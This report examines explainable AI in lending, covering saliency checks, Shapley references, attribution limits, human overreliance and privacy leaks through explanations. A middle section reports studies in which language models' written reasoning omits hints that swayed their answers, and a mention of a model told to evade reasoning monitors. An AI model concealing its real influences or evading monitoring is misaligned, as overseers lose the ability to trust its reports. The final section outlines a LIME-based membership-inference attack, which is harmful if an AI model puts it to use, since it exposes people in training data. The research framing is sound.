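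Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a neural network has learned. These maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise the wrong labels. It reached over 95 per cent accuracy on those images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map stays the same after either change, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

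The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when all the weights were random. GradCAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The results for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The signs of the pixels, which show whether each counts for or against the answer, soon became unrelated to the original signs, but a person could still make out the shape of a bird after several stages of randomisation.

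Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model, produces very similar pictures. An analyst who saw the outline of the bird might conclude that the network had used the right part of the photograph, even though the outline came from the photograph itself.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains one object, a map may highlight it whether or not the network has learned anything. The study therefore used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. The relevant object was known in each case, so a correct map had to highlight it. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, so its 2018 failures do not show that the method fails in general, although they still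 show that a convincing map can be uninformative.

Researchers continue to use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model and reported that the maps changed a great deal. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### One score, several reference people

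Shapley values depend on the reference. Comparing the applicant with a low-income borrower, for instance, made her income seem irrelevant. The table adds two more references for her score of 10. The reference in the last row is the average score of the four groups of applicants, assuming the groups are equally common.

| Reference | Reference score | Share of low income | Share of arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
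| Ordinary income, no arrears | 50 | −15 | −25 |
| Low income, no arrears | 40 | 0 | −30 |
| Ordinary income, arrears | 30 | −20 | 0 |
| Average of all four groups | 32.5 | −8.75 | −13.75 |

Every row adds up correctly. The second row would show zero for income whatever the model did, because the applicant and the reference person have the same income. Income therefore cannot account for any difference between their results, even if the model heavily penalises low income.

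The bank therefore has to justify its choice of reference by the purpose of the explanation, because the formula for Shapley values does not justify it. A debt adviser whose client cannot increase her income might reasonably compare her with other people on low incomes. An inspector who suspects that the bank penalises low incomes needs a reference person with an ordinary income.

The average depends on whose applications the bank includes, even though it may look neutral. If the bank averaged only over low-income applicants, the share attributed to income would again be zero.

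### What an attribution cannot reveal

Applicants may also misread an attribution that uses a sensible reference. Suppose two banks score people on income alone, and both give an applicant 60 points against an average of 50. Income is the only input, so both attributions give it +10. But at her level of income, one bank's model adds a point for every extra 1,000 euros and the other's subtracts one, so she cannot tell from the +10 whether earning more would raise her score.

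Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general version of this result. It applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The shares add up to the difference between the output and the reference.
- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, the share of each input is the one it would receive if that input's effect were the whole model.

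SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses the share of income to judge whether a raise would increase or reduce the applicant's score. Let *a* be the probability that she gives the right answer when a raise would help, and *b* the probability that she does so when it would hurt, each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem implies that

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so no rule for interpreting the share can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof uses pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but differ elsewhere by just enough to get the same attribution.

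The theorem is about the worst case, and it assumes that the model could be almost any function that a flexible type of model, such as a neural network, can represent. It also assumes inputs that can take many values, unlike the yes-or-no inputs in the four-score example. It therefore does not show that every SHAP chart is wrong. If the model is known to be linear, for example, most methods describe it correctly.

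Bilodeau and colleagues therefore checked whether real networks behave better than the worst case. They used five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. They then used the explanations to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Finally, they compared the predictions with what happened when they changed the inputs.

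SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. On tabular data, simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because they focus on small changes around the case being explained. On images, no method was much better than guessing. The experiments covered only neural networks, so they do not show how often SHAP would mislead a lender that uses tree-based models such as XGBoost, which are also competitive in credit scoring.

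If the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, Bilodeau and colleagues would have the bank change the income and run the model again. This takes little computation for one input and one proposed change, but much more when many inputs can vary together. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to detect, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a model responds to any of ten pixels in an image. The bank can run that many queries, but an applicant usually has no access to the model and depends on the bank to test the right changes.

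### When methods disagree

Many data scientists apply several explanation methods to the same output for reassurance. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology or financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

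The interviewees mostly ignored differences in the exact numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. By this standard, LIME's −18 and −28 agree with the Shapley values of −15 and −25 in the credit example. The Shapley values of −20 and 0, which come from comparing the applicant with someone who also has arrears, disagree with both. Changing the reference can therefore affect an explanation more than changing the method.

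Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets. The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the proportion of the top inputs that two explanations have in common:

number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

If two lists of five inputs share three, the result is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the same order or the same sign.

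On data that described criminal defendants using seven inputs, the methods agreed fairly well about which five inputs mattered most. This is weak evidence, because any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings of all seven inputs that ran in opposite directions for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which had twenty inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of less than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered.

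The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons given concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third how well the explanation matched the participant's intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations and would tend to reject one that had found a strange but real fault. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36 per cent had no clear way to resolve them, and only 14 per cent proposed to measure faithfulness.

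The two explanations can disagree and both be accurate, because a gradient describes a small change while a Shapley value describes the distance from a reference. But if a bank puts only one of them in its letter, it chooses what the applicant will regard as the reason she was refused.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. A bank could then decide how much disagreement to tolerate while building a model, instead of discovering the problem afterwards. Such a model may be easier to describe, but different methods can give the same wrong explanation, so the bank would still have to test the explanations. Researchers have also shown that people can make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

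### The reasons that language models give

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a bank used one to assess loan files, the written reasoning would look like a complete record of how the model reached its recommendation. Researchers test such records by adding something to the input that is meant to influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

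Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of this kind in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, including a suggestion from someone else, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information that the model was supposedly not authorised to have. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning counted as faithful if it mentioned the hint. According to Richard Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed justification was not necessarily a complete one.

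In a loan file, the equivalent of a hint could be a colleague's note recommending refusal. The model might follow the note but explain the refusal with several paragraphs about arrears. Even if every statement about the arrears were true, the applicant would not learn that she was refused because of the note.

Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The reasoning mentioned the influential hint in between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the influential hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, the reasoning mentioned it only 35.5 per cent of the time. A model's family and training predicted its results better than its size did, so a bank cannot assume that a larger model will give more faithful explanations.

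These percentages depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a model acknowledged a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4 per cent as faithful, the same search supplemented by three language models rated 82.6 per cent, and a stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 69.7 per cent. For hints that a professor favoured an answer, the second and third methods gave 97.3 and 53.9 per cent.

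Most of that gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A model's reasoning may note that a professor prefers answer B, then offer separate arguments for B as if the professor's opinion had made no difference. A phrase search counts this as faithful, while a stricter judge may not. The choice of method also changes which model looks best, since Qwen3.5-27B came first by the more generous method and seventh by the stricter one. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90 per cent faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier explains how it measured this.

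Testing with only one kind of hint can also give a misleading result. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A bank that tested its system only with misleading notes might conclude that the reasoning mentions every influence, and overlook useful information that the system relies on without mentioning.

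An applicant or caseworker may see only the model's final answer, which often omits things the model wrote in its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. The words appeared in both in 32.4 per cent of cases and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because he searched for words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can turn up in a long text for unrelated reasons. A bank that shows its caseworkers only the answer therefore cannot assume that it summarises everything the model wrote.

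A model may reach its answer before it writes the reasoning that appears to explain it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the final answer in two models' internal representations while the models were still writing. On easy questions that mainly required recall, they could identify the answer long before it appeared in the text. On difficult science questions, the written reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer, and changes of direction in the text usually coincided with large changes in the internal prediction. Written reasoning may therefore be least informative in routine cases, which include many loan files.

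*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on naturally worded questions without planted hints. Some models showed systematic biases that did not appear in their stated reasoning, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts. Reasoning models did better than others but still sometimes reasoned unfaithfully.

Developers' own reports do not settle whether a model's explanations are true to the system. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". But Anthropic is assessing its own product, and reasoning can predict what a model will do next without listing everything that influenced it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6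 Astra. However, OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

A caseworker who deletes the arrears from the file and asks the model again tests only a reason included in its explanation. To find an influence that the explanation omitted, such as the colleague's note, she has to suspect the note and remove it too.

### What a controller may claim

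The bank can safely tell the applicant what it has checked on the model that scored her. With two queries, it can establish that she would have received the loan without the recent arrears, and that an ordinary income alone would not have been enough. Both statements are exact, and the bank can make them without knowing how the model works inside.

If the bank gives her an attribution, it should tell her who the reference applicant is and that the shares are only one way of dividing the difference. It should not tell her that her income played no part because its share was zero, or that earning more would help because its share was positive. To support either claim, the bank must query the model separately. To support a general claim, such as that the model does not use postcodes, it must test the model on many applications.

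Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, considers post-hoc explanations too unreliable for identifying or overturning unfair decisions, and he wants the law to limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models. His objection is strong when a bank offers a SHAP chart as its only evidence, but less so when the bank has run a counterfactual through the real model, because that result is not an approximation. However, the bank chooses which counterfactuals to run, so it could truthfully report the effect of an applicant's arrears and still draw attention away from the effect of their postcode.

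Bank staff can use less certain explanations. Robbins suggests that an explanation of a model that detects skin cancer could serve as a "hypothesis generator", pointing researchers to a feature they would then test. An engineer can treat a surprising SHAP value the same way. If the value is wrong, she has lost an afternoon, but an applicant who is given it as the reason for her refusal may spend months trying to fix the wrong problem.

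If the bank uses a language model, it can report the reasons in the model's output and which of them it tested. It should not present that output as a record of how the model reached its recommendation. For any model more complicated than a scorecard, the bank should keep the applicant's data, the version of the model that scored her and the queries the bank ran, so that a supervisory authority or court can repeat the queries.

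## What people understand and how explanations change their decisions

A letter can describe a credit model accurately without helping the applicant understand why the bank refused her. Cervera Navas wanted explanations that more than a handful of experts could follow, and he hoped that users would then help verify decisions. Researchers can ask people questions to test whether they understand an explanation, but to test whether it improves their decisions, researchers have to include some wrong outputs and see whether people reject them.

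### What people look for in an explanation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, writes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that most XAI researchers have relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another.

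Miller found that explanations are contrastive. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the foil. His example is an imaginary program that identifies spiders, insects and similar animals in photographs. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", the answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That answer doesn't help someone who expected "octopus", since an octopus can have eight legs too. That user needs to know that the program only classifies arthropods.

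Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller and two colleagues point out in *Explainable AI* (2017) that the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. A bank therefore doesn't have to describe its whole model to tell an applicant why it refused her instead of approving her.

People who ask why something happened often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unstated. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), they ask when an event surprises them because they expected something different. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may have expected the full loan, a smaller loan, or the same treatment as her brother. The reference applicant in a Shapley calculation is also a foil, but the bank chooses it, and it may not be the one she had in mind.

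Miller describes an experiment that supports the link between explanation and imagined alternatives. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two balls collide, after which one ball went through a gate or missed it. When participants judged what would have happened without the collision, their eyes followed the path that ball would have taken.

People seldom expect an explanation to list every cause and are usually satisfied with one or two. They also prefer causes to probabilities, and a statistical generalisation does not satisfy them unless they are also told why it holds.

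This preference is awkward for lenders. When a credit agency such as SCHUFA scores an applicant, a true explanation may be that people with similar records have often failed to repay. People find this kind of explanation unsatisfying. The bank could make its letter to the applicant more satisfying by adding that her missed payments show she cannot manage money, but the model contains no such finding.

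Miller's last finding is that explanation is social. People usually explain things in conversation, and a good explainer considers what the listener already knows. An applicant who gets her explanation in a letter has no one there to answer when she objects that she paid the debt in March.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thought contrast was less important because traditional theories of explanation can deal with it. His objection is to the theory, so a bank can ignore it when writing a useful letter. A bigger limitation is that Miller reviewed how people explain things, not which explanations lead to good decisions. He acknowledges that cognitive biases affect which causes people select. An applicant may want an explanation with one familiar cause and no statistics, but that explanation may leave out the reason she would have contested.

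### One refusal, four readers

The applicant with a low income and recent arrears scored 10 points at a bank that requires 35. The table shows how the bank could explain this score to four people.

| Reader | Question | Explanation | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me instead of approving me? | "We would have approved the loan without the missed payments in March and April. Please tell us if our record is wrong." | Correct the record, contest the refusal, or wait and reapply |
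| Caseworker | Should I follow this score or depart from it? | "The score reflects income and payment record only. The model has no information about why she missed the payments." | Look in the file for a reason, such as a stay in hospital |
| Auditor | Why do arrears cost some people more than others? | "Arrears cost people with low incomes 30 points and everyone else 20. Here are the refusal and default rates for each group." | Check whether the data justify the difference |
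| Developer | Why did she score 10, when the separate deductions would give 20? | "The model subtracts another 10 points for the combination. Only 40 training cases had both problems." | Test the extra deduction on new data |

All four explanations can be true, and none is a simplified version of another. The developer's explanation contains more technical detail than the applicant's, but it omits the missed payments in March and April, which the applicant would need to check. The caseworker's explanation is mainly about information the model was not given. No feature-attribution method would produce it, because these methods divide the score among the model's inputs.

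Somebody therefore has to write each explanation for its reader, and the developer is not the obvious choice. Miller argues that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to a layperson, a problem he and his colleagues call "the inmates running the asylum". The EDPS made much the same point in its 2023 TechDispatch.

Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) suggest involving everyone concerned from the beginning, rather than relying on a post-hoc method to produce an understandable explanation at the end. They recommend documenting a system's rationale, development and input data, for example in datasheets, so that expert users can understand the process and explain it to lay users. This would help the caseworker in the table, who can only learn what the model leaves out if somebody wrote it down.

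The Lamarr Institute's *Explanation good, all good?* proposes an interactive form in which loan applicants can change the input data themselves. Someone who had expected a smaller loan could enter the smaller amount, and someone who suspected that her address mattered could change it. The form would fit Miller's findings well, because each applicant could choose her own foil and ask follow-up questions. A bank would also find it harder to report only the counterfactuals that suit it. However, applicants could change only the fields the bank includes, and they might not think to change the one that mattered.

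### What legal experts found lacking

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed XAI outputs to legal experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They contacted about thirty people, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and held six interviews of about half an hour each.

For the questionnaire, the experts imagined that they were legal consultants at a bank whose system had refused a customer a loan. The system was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and was 81.5 per cent accurate. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and two of three local explanations:

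- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- altered applications that would have succeeded, produced by a program called DiCE
- an if-then rule for the refusal and another for approval, produced by a program called LORE

Each expert judged these explanations for a customer whom the model had rightly classified as high-risk and for one whom it had classified wrongly.

Most of the experts did not find the explanations helpful for understanding the decision or suitable for assessing whether it was lawful. They were least satisfied with the global SHAP chart, which contained nothing about the individual customer. One expert suspected the chart was misleading because it seemed to suggest that a customer could improve her chances by moving money from savings to a current account. Another could not see how to use it to build a "coherent argument" that a person was creditworthy.

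Some experts thought the local SHAP chart would show a customer where to ask more questions, while others found it confusing and would have preferred plain text. Reactions to LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the alternatives, but the researchers had only four sets of answers about it.

A small majority thought a customer could use the DiCE explanations to contest the decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One thought such an explanation would make a customer happy, since it told her how to improve her creditworthiness, but could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it might be sufficient to tell people how a change in their data would have affected the result. The experts' answers suggest that a customer who suspects discrimination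 would need more than that.

Several experts also felt that a justification was missing. They could see how the customer's data had led to a refusal, but not why the bank was entitled to treat those data as reasons. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why", "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. A SHAP chart can show how the customer's score came about, but only the bank can say what purpose penalising arrears serves and why that purpose is legitimate.

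The experts did not all agree that an explanation should do this. One said that explanations are usually meant for understanding causes, not for establishing lawfulness. Another cared mainly about having an efficient procedure for challenging a decision, however understandable the rules were. As in Bovens's account of accountability, an XAI method cannot provide such a procedure.

State and colleagues recommend combining text with charts, using plain language, avoiding mathematics and adding the motives behind the decision. They also suggest layered explanations, in which a reader sees a short version first and can open a longer one. Layers make it easier to be both brief and complete, but a bank could also use them to hide things. If the short version mentions arrears and income appears only on the third page, many applicants will never learn that income played a part.

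Nine experts are too few to show what lawyers in general think, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The researchers also assumed that the explanations were truthful. The experts could only guess what an ordinary customer would understand, and one doubted that an average user exists. Tests with the intended readers would provide better evidence, but according to a 2023 survey cited in the study, only about a fifth of XAI methods had been evaluated with users.

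### Persuasion and cultural filters

Cervera Navas reported a concern from the 2023 workshop that explanations might become "convincing rather than informative". He gave no evidence for this, and persuasion is not always harmful. If a score is right, a caseworker who doubts it should become more confident after reading the explanation. The explanation does harm if it makes her just as confident in a wrong score. An experiment testing explanations must therefore include both right and wrong outputs, because any persuasive explanation would look useful if all the outputs were right.

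He also wrote that "cultural filters" can play a role, but gave no example. The concern is reasonable in a union with 24 official languages. The CJEU found different shades of "meaningful" in translations of the GDPR, but this does not show that a Dutch and a Romanian applicant would respond differently to the same explanation.

The study of clinicians that the EDPS cites in its later work also leaves this question open. The researchers excluded 12 responses from outside the United States because there were so few, and because doctors elsewhere might be trained differently and choose treatments differently. For now, an institution that serves people in several countries would have to test its explanations in each of them.

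### Clinicians and wrong advice

For that study, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician considered five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made every third one wrong. One of the wrong recommendations listed venlafaxine as the top choice for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines advise against the drug for such patients.

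Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had one of three kinds:

- **Placebo.** A sentence said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
- **Features.** The screen highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- **Rules of thumb.** The screen showed relevant prescribing advice from specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who cannot sleep.

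Five experienced specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating of the drug she chose. The table gives the average scores.

| Explanation | With a right recommendation | With a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
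| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without any recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299, a statistically significant drop. Correct recommendations raised it to 0.384, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The EDPS's 2025 TechDispatch, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, uses the study as its example of how explanations can mislead. The EDPS notes that accuracy fell significantly when clinicians received wrong recommendations with limited but easily interpretable explanations, and infers that simple explanations may encourage people to rely on wrong advice.

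The data support the weaker conclusion that wrong advice did harm and explanations did not reliably prevent it. They do not establish that explanations made the harm worse. The significant drop, from 0.357 to 0.262, is between no recommendation and a wrong recommendation with highlighted features. More than half of that drop also occurred when the wrong recommendation had no explanation. The highlighted features may have caused the remaining drop, from 0.298 to 0.262, but Jacobs and colleagues do not report a significant difference between wrong recommendations with and without them.

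The clinicians did not notice that they were doing worse. They were about as confident in their choices with wrong recommendations as with right ones. They rated the wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful, at 3.40 on a five-point scale compared with 3.52 for the right ones.

The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Always following the recommendations would have earned a score of 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with the recommendations, almost exactly what they scored without them. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug in only 5 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent among those not at all familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians were, the more helpful they tended to find the recommendations. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether its doctors follow a system's advice by asking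 whether they find the system useful.

The experiment has limits. The patients were imaginary, the clinicians received a $20 gift card, and poor choices harmed nobody. Experts can reasonably disagree about antidepressants, so a low score does not always mean a bad decision. The researchers also told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so they could not learn how far to trust any one model.

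### Other experiments on reliance

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found clearer evidence of persuasion, and the EDPS cites their work to warn that explanations can increase overreliance. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

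This is close to what the workshop participants feared. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept any answer helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. These effects can cancel out, in which case average accuracy would show neither.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, the person or the AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference.

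The meta-analysis suggests that Jacobs's result is not unusual, but it does not prove that explanations are useless, because it averages over many kinds of explanation and many tasks. If some explanations help people find errors and others make them more trusting, the average effect may be close to zero. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, people tended to make the results worse by overruling it at the wrong times.

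### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce overreliance. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes and explanations, and the reward for a correct answer.

They started from the idea that people decide, consciously or not, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. In an easy maze, someone can check the answer by finding the exit herself, so an explanation saves her little work. In a hard maze, finding the exit takes a long time, but she can follow the route the AI has marked and see whether it runs into a wall. Explanations did reduce overreliance in hard mazes. People relied more on wrong answers when the explanations were harder to follow, and less when a correct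 answer earned them more money.

The EDPS similarly concludes from the study that people value explanations most when tasks are difficult, explanations are simple and there are incentives such as money, and that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias.

These results are compatible with those of Jacobs and Bansal if explanations help only when **they let people test the output with less effort than solving the task themselves**. People must also have a reason to make that effort. They can easily test a marked route through a maze, because a wrong route visibly crosses a wall.

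The highlighted features in the antidepressant study do not let clinicians test the recommendation. A patient can have high blood pressure whether or not the recommended drug is suitable. To see that venlafaxine was a poor choice, a clinician still had to know how it affects such patients, and with that knowledge she could have found the answer without the explanation. The rules of thumb came closer to a test because they linked symptoms to drugs. Clinicians given these rules also scored highest on average when the recommendation was wrong, though the differences are too uncertain to confirm the theory.

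In Bansal's review task, reading the whole review was probably not much more work than reading the highlighted words, so the explanation could save little effort. Participants may also have taken a few words that agreed with the AI's answer as enough evidence to stop reading.

Lending meets this condition only in part. If an explanation attributes a low score to missed payments, a caseworker can quickly check the payment record and may find that the payments belong to another customer with the same name. But she cannot check whether the applicant would repay the loan in the way that a route through the maze can be checked against its walls. The explanation can therefore help her find errors in the data, but it makes the prediction itself only slightly easier to check.

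The EDPS recognises part of this problem. It notes that in credit scoring and assessments of job performance, operators often lack a natural baseline for judging a decision, and it sees clear advantages in interpretable models for such cases. With a scorecard, a caseworker can check the arithmetic and see whether the bank counts something it should not, but she still cannot tell from it whether the applicant will repay.

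The maze experiments don't prove that the condition always holds. Participants knew that every maze had a correct answer, and they had little to lose. A caseworker may have forty files to finish by evening and a manager who dislikes delays, so even a one-minute check is hard to make time for.

### Why the EDPS became more doubtful

In September 2025, the EDPS included "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" in a list of flawed assumptions. It said only that this assumption "can sometimes be misleading", and it accepted that explanations can help people understand how a system generally works.

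The European Data Protection Supervisor's main argument is that human supervision matters most in exceptional cases, where explanations help least. It says explainable AI tools usually clarify routine decisions and may not expose a model's limits in unusual situations. Users may then gain false confidence and stop questioning the system's assumptions. A coherent explanation can even make a biased model look legitimate.

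The antidepressant study does not test this argument directly, because the researchers introduced errors into recommendations for ordinary patients, not unusual ones. But there is good reason to accept the argument. Suppose an applicant missed two payments because her bank's computer system failed. An attribution would correctly show the arrears as the main cause of her low score but omit the computer failure, because the model had no information about it. The explanation would be faithful to the model and still direct the caseworker away from the fact that should change the decision.

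The argument is weaker when applied to people who build or audit systems. The researchers who used LIME to show that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting" were examining the model itself and had time to investigate a strange result. The 2025 TechDispatch concentrates on operators who supervise a system in use and have to intervene before its output takes effect, so the doubts it raises apply mainly to them. A method that fails these operators may still be valuable to a developer.

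Directly after the antidepressant example, the EDPS says that affected people must still receive explanations clear enough to let them understand, review and challenge a decision. Later in the publication, it lists explainable decisions among the technical measures for effective oversight. It recommends SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as practical tools for models too complex to be interpretable, but warns that they cannot fully replace interpretable models.

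These positions are consistent if operators need explanations but explanations alone are not a safeguard. In 2023, Cervera Navas assumed that explanations would lead users to verify decisions. The 2025 text no longer assumes this and leaves organisations to show that it happens, which they can test before they introduce a system. A bank could give two groups of caseworkers the same files, some with planted errors, and show the explanations to only one group. If that group approves and refuses with more confidence but catches no more errors than the other group, the bank should not count the explanations as a check on its model.

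## What explanations can give away

A bank's explanation to an applicant can also be useful to other people. In his 2023 post for the EDPS, Cervera Navas names three things that explanations might disclose: personal information, commercially sensitive details of a model, and enough of the model's logic for people to exploit it. Each disclosure harms different people, so a measure that protects the bank's model may not protect its customers.

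### Finding out who was in the training data

A model usually fits its training records better than new ones. Training tends to push the boundary between approval and refusal away from those records, so reversing the result often takes a larger change for someone whose record the bank used in training. A counterfactual explanation shows how large that change is. Anyone who already has a copy of a person's data could submit it and use the counterfactual to guess whether the person was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference.

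Correctly guessing that a person's data was used to train a bank's model reveals little more than that the person once borrowed from the bank, but the same guess about a hospital's model trained only on cancer patients reveals a diagnosis. The people at risk are former customers or patients, who may have nothing to do with the decision that the organisation is explaining.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, made the first extensive study of this risk. Half of the records they tested came from the training data, so guessing which ones would be right 50 per cent of the time. Gradient-based explanations allowed an attacker to do better than that on shopping and hospital records with hundreds or thousands of inputs. The attack failed on two datasets with far fewer inputs, where the models did about as well on new records as on training records. It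 also failed with LIME, and the researchers conjectured that methods like it, which vary the input, were not vulnerable.

Newer results contradict that conjecture. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, use the simple formula that LIME fits around a case to estimate how far the case is from the boundary:

distance = |g(x) − 0.5| / ‖w‖

Here g(x) is the formula's score for the person, 0.5 is the cutoff between the two results, and ‖w‖ is the size of the formula's weights. The attacker needs as few as 30 records of known membership to set a threshold, and then only one query per person. An earlier attack that did not use explanations needed about 2,500. The table shows how often the new attack was right.

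| Data | Inputs per record | With LIME | With three counterfactual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 600 | 85% | 85–95% |
| Locations | 446 | 71% | 74–80% |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 64% | 63–82% |
| Adult (US census) | 14 | Near chance | 49–51% |

A scorecard with a dozen inputs and many thousands of training records is more like the census model than like the others. A bank has more reason to worry about what its explanations give away if it trains a neural network with several hundred inputs on a small number of borrowers.

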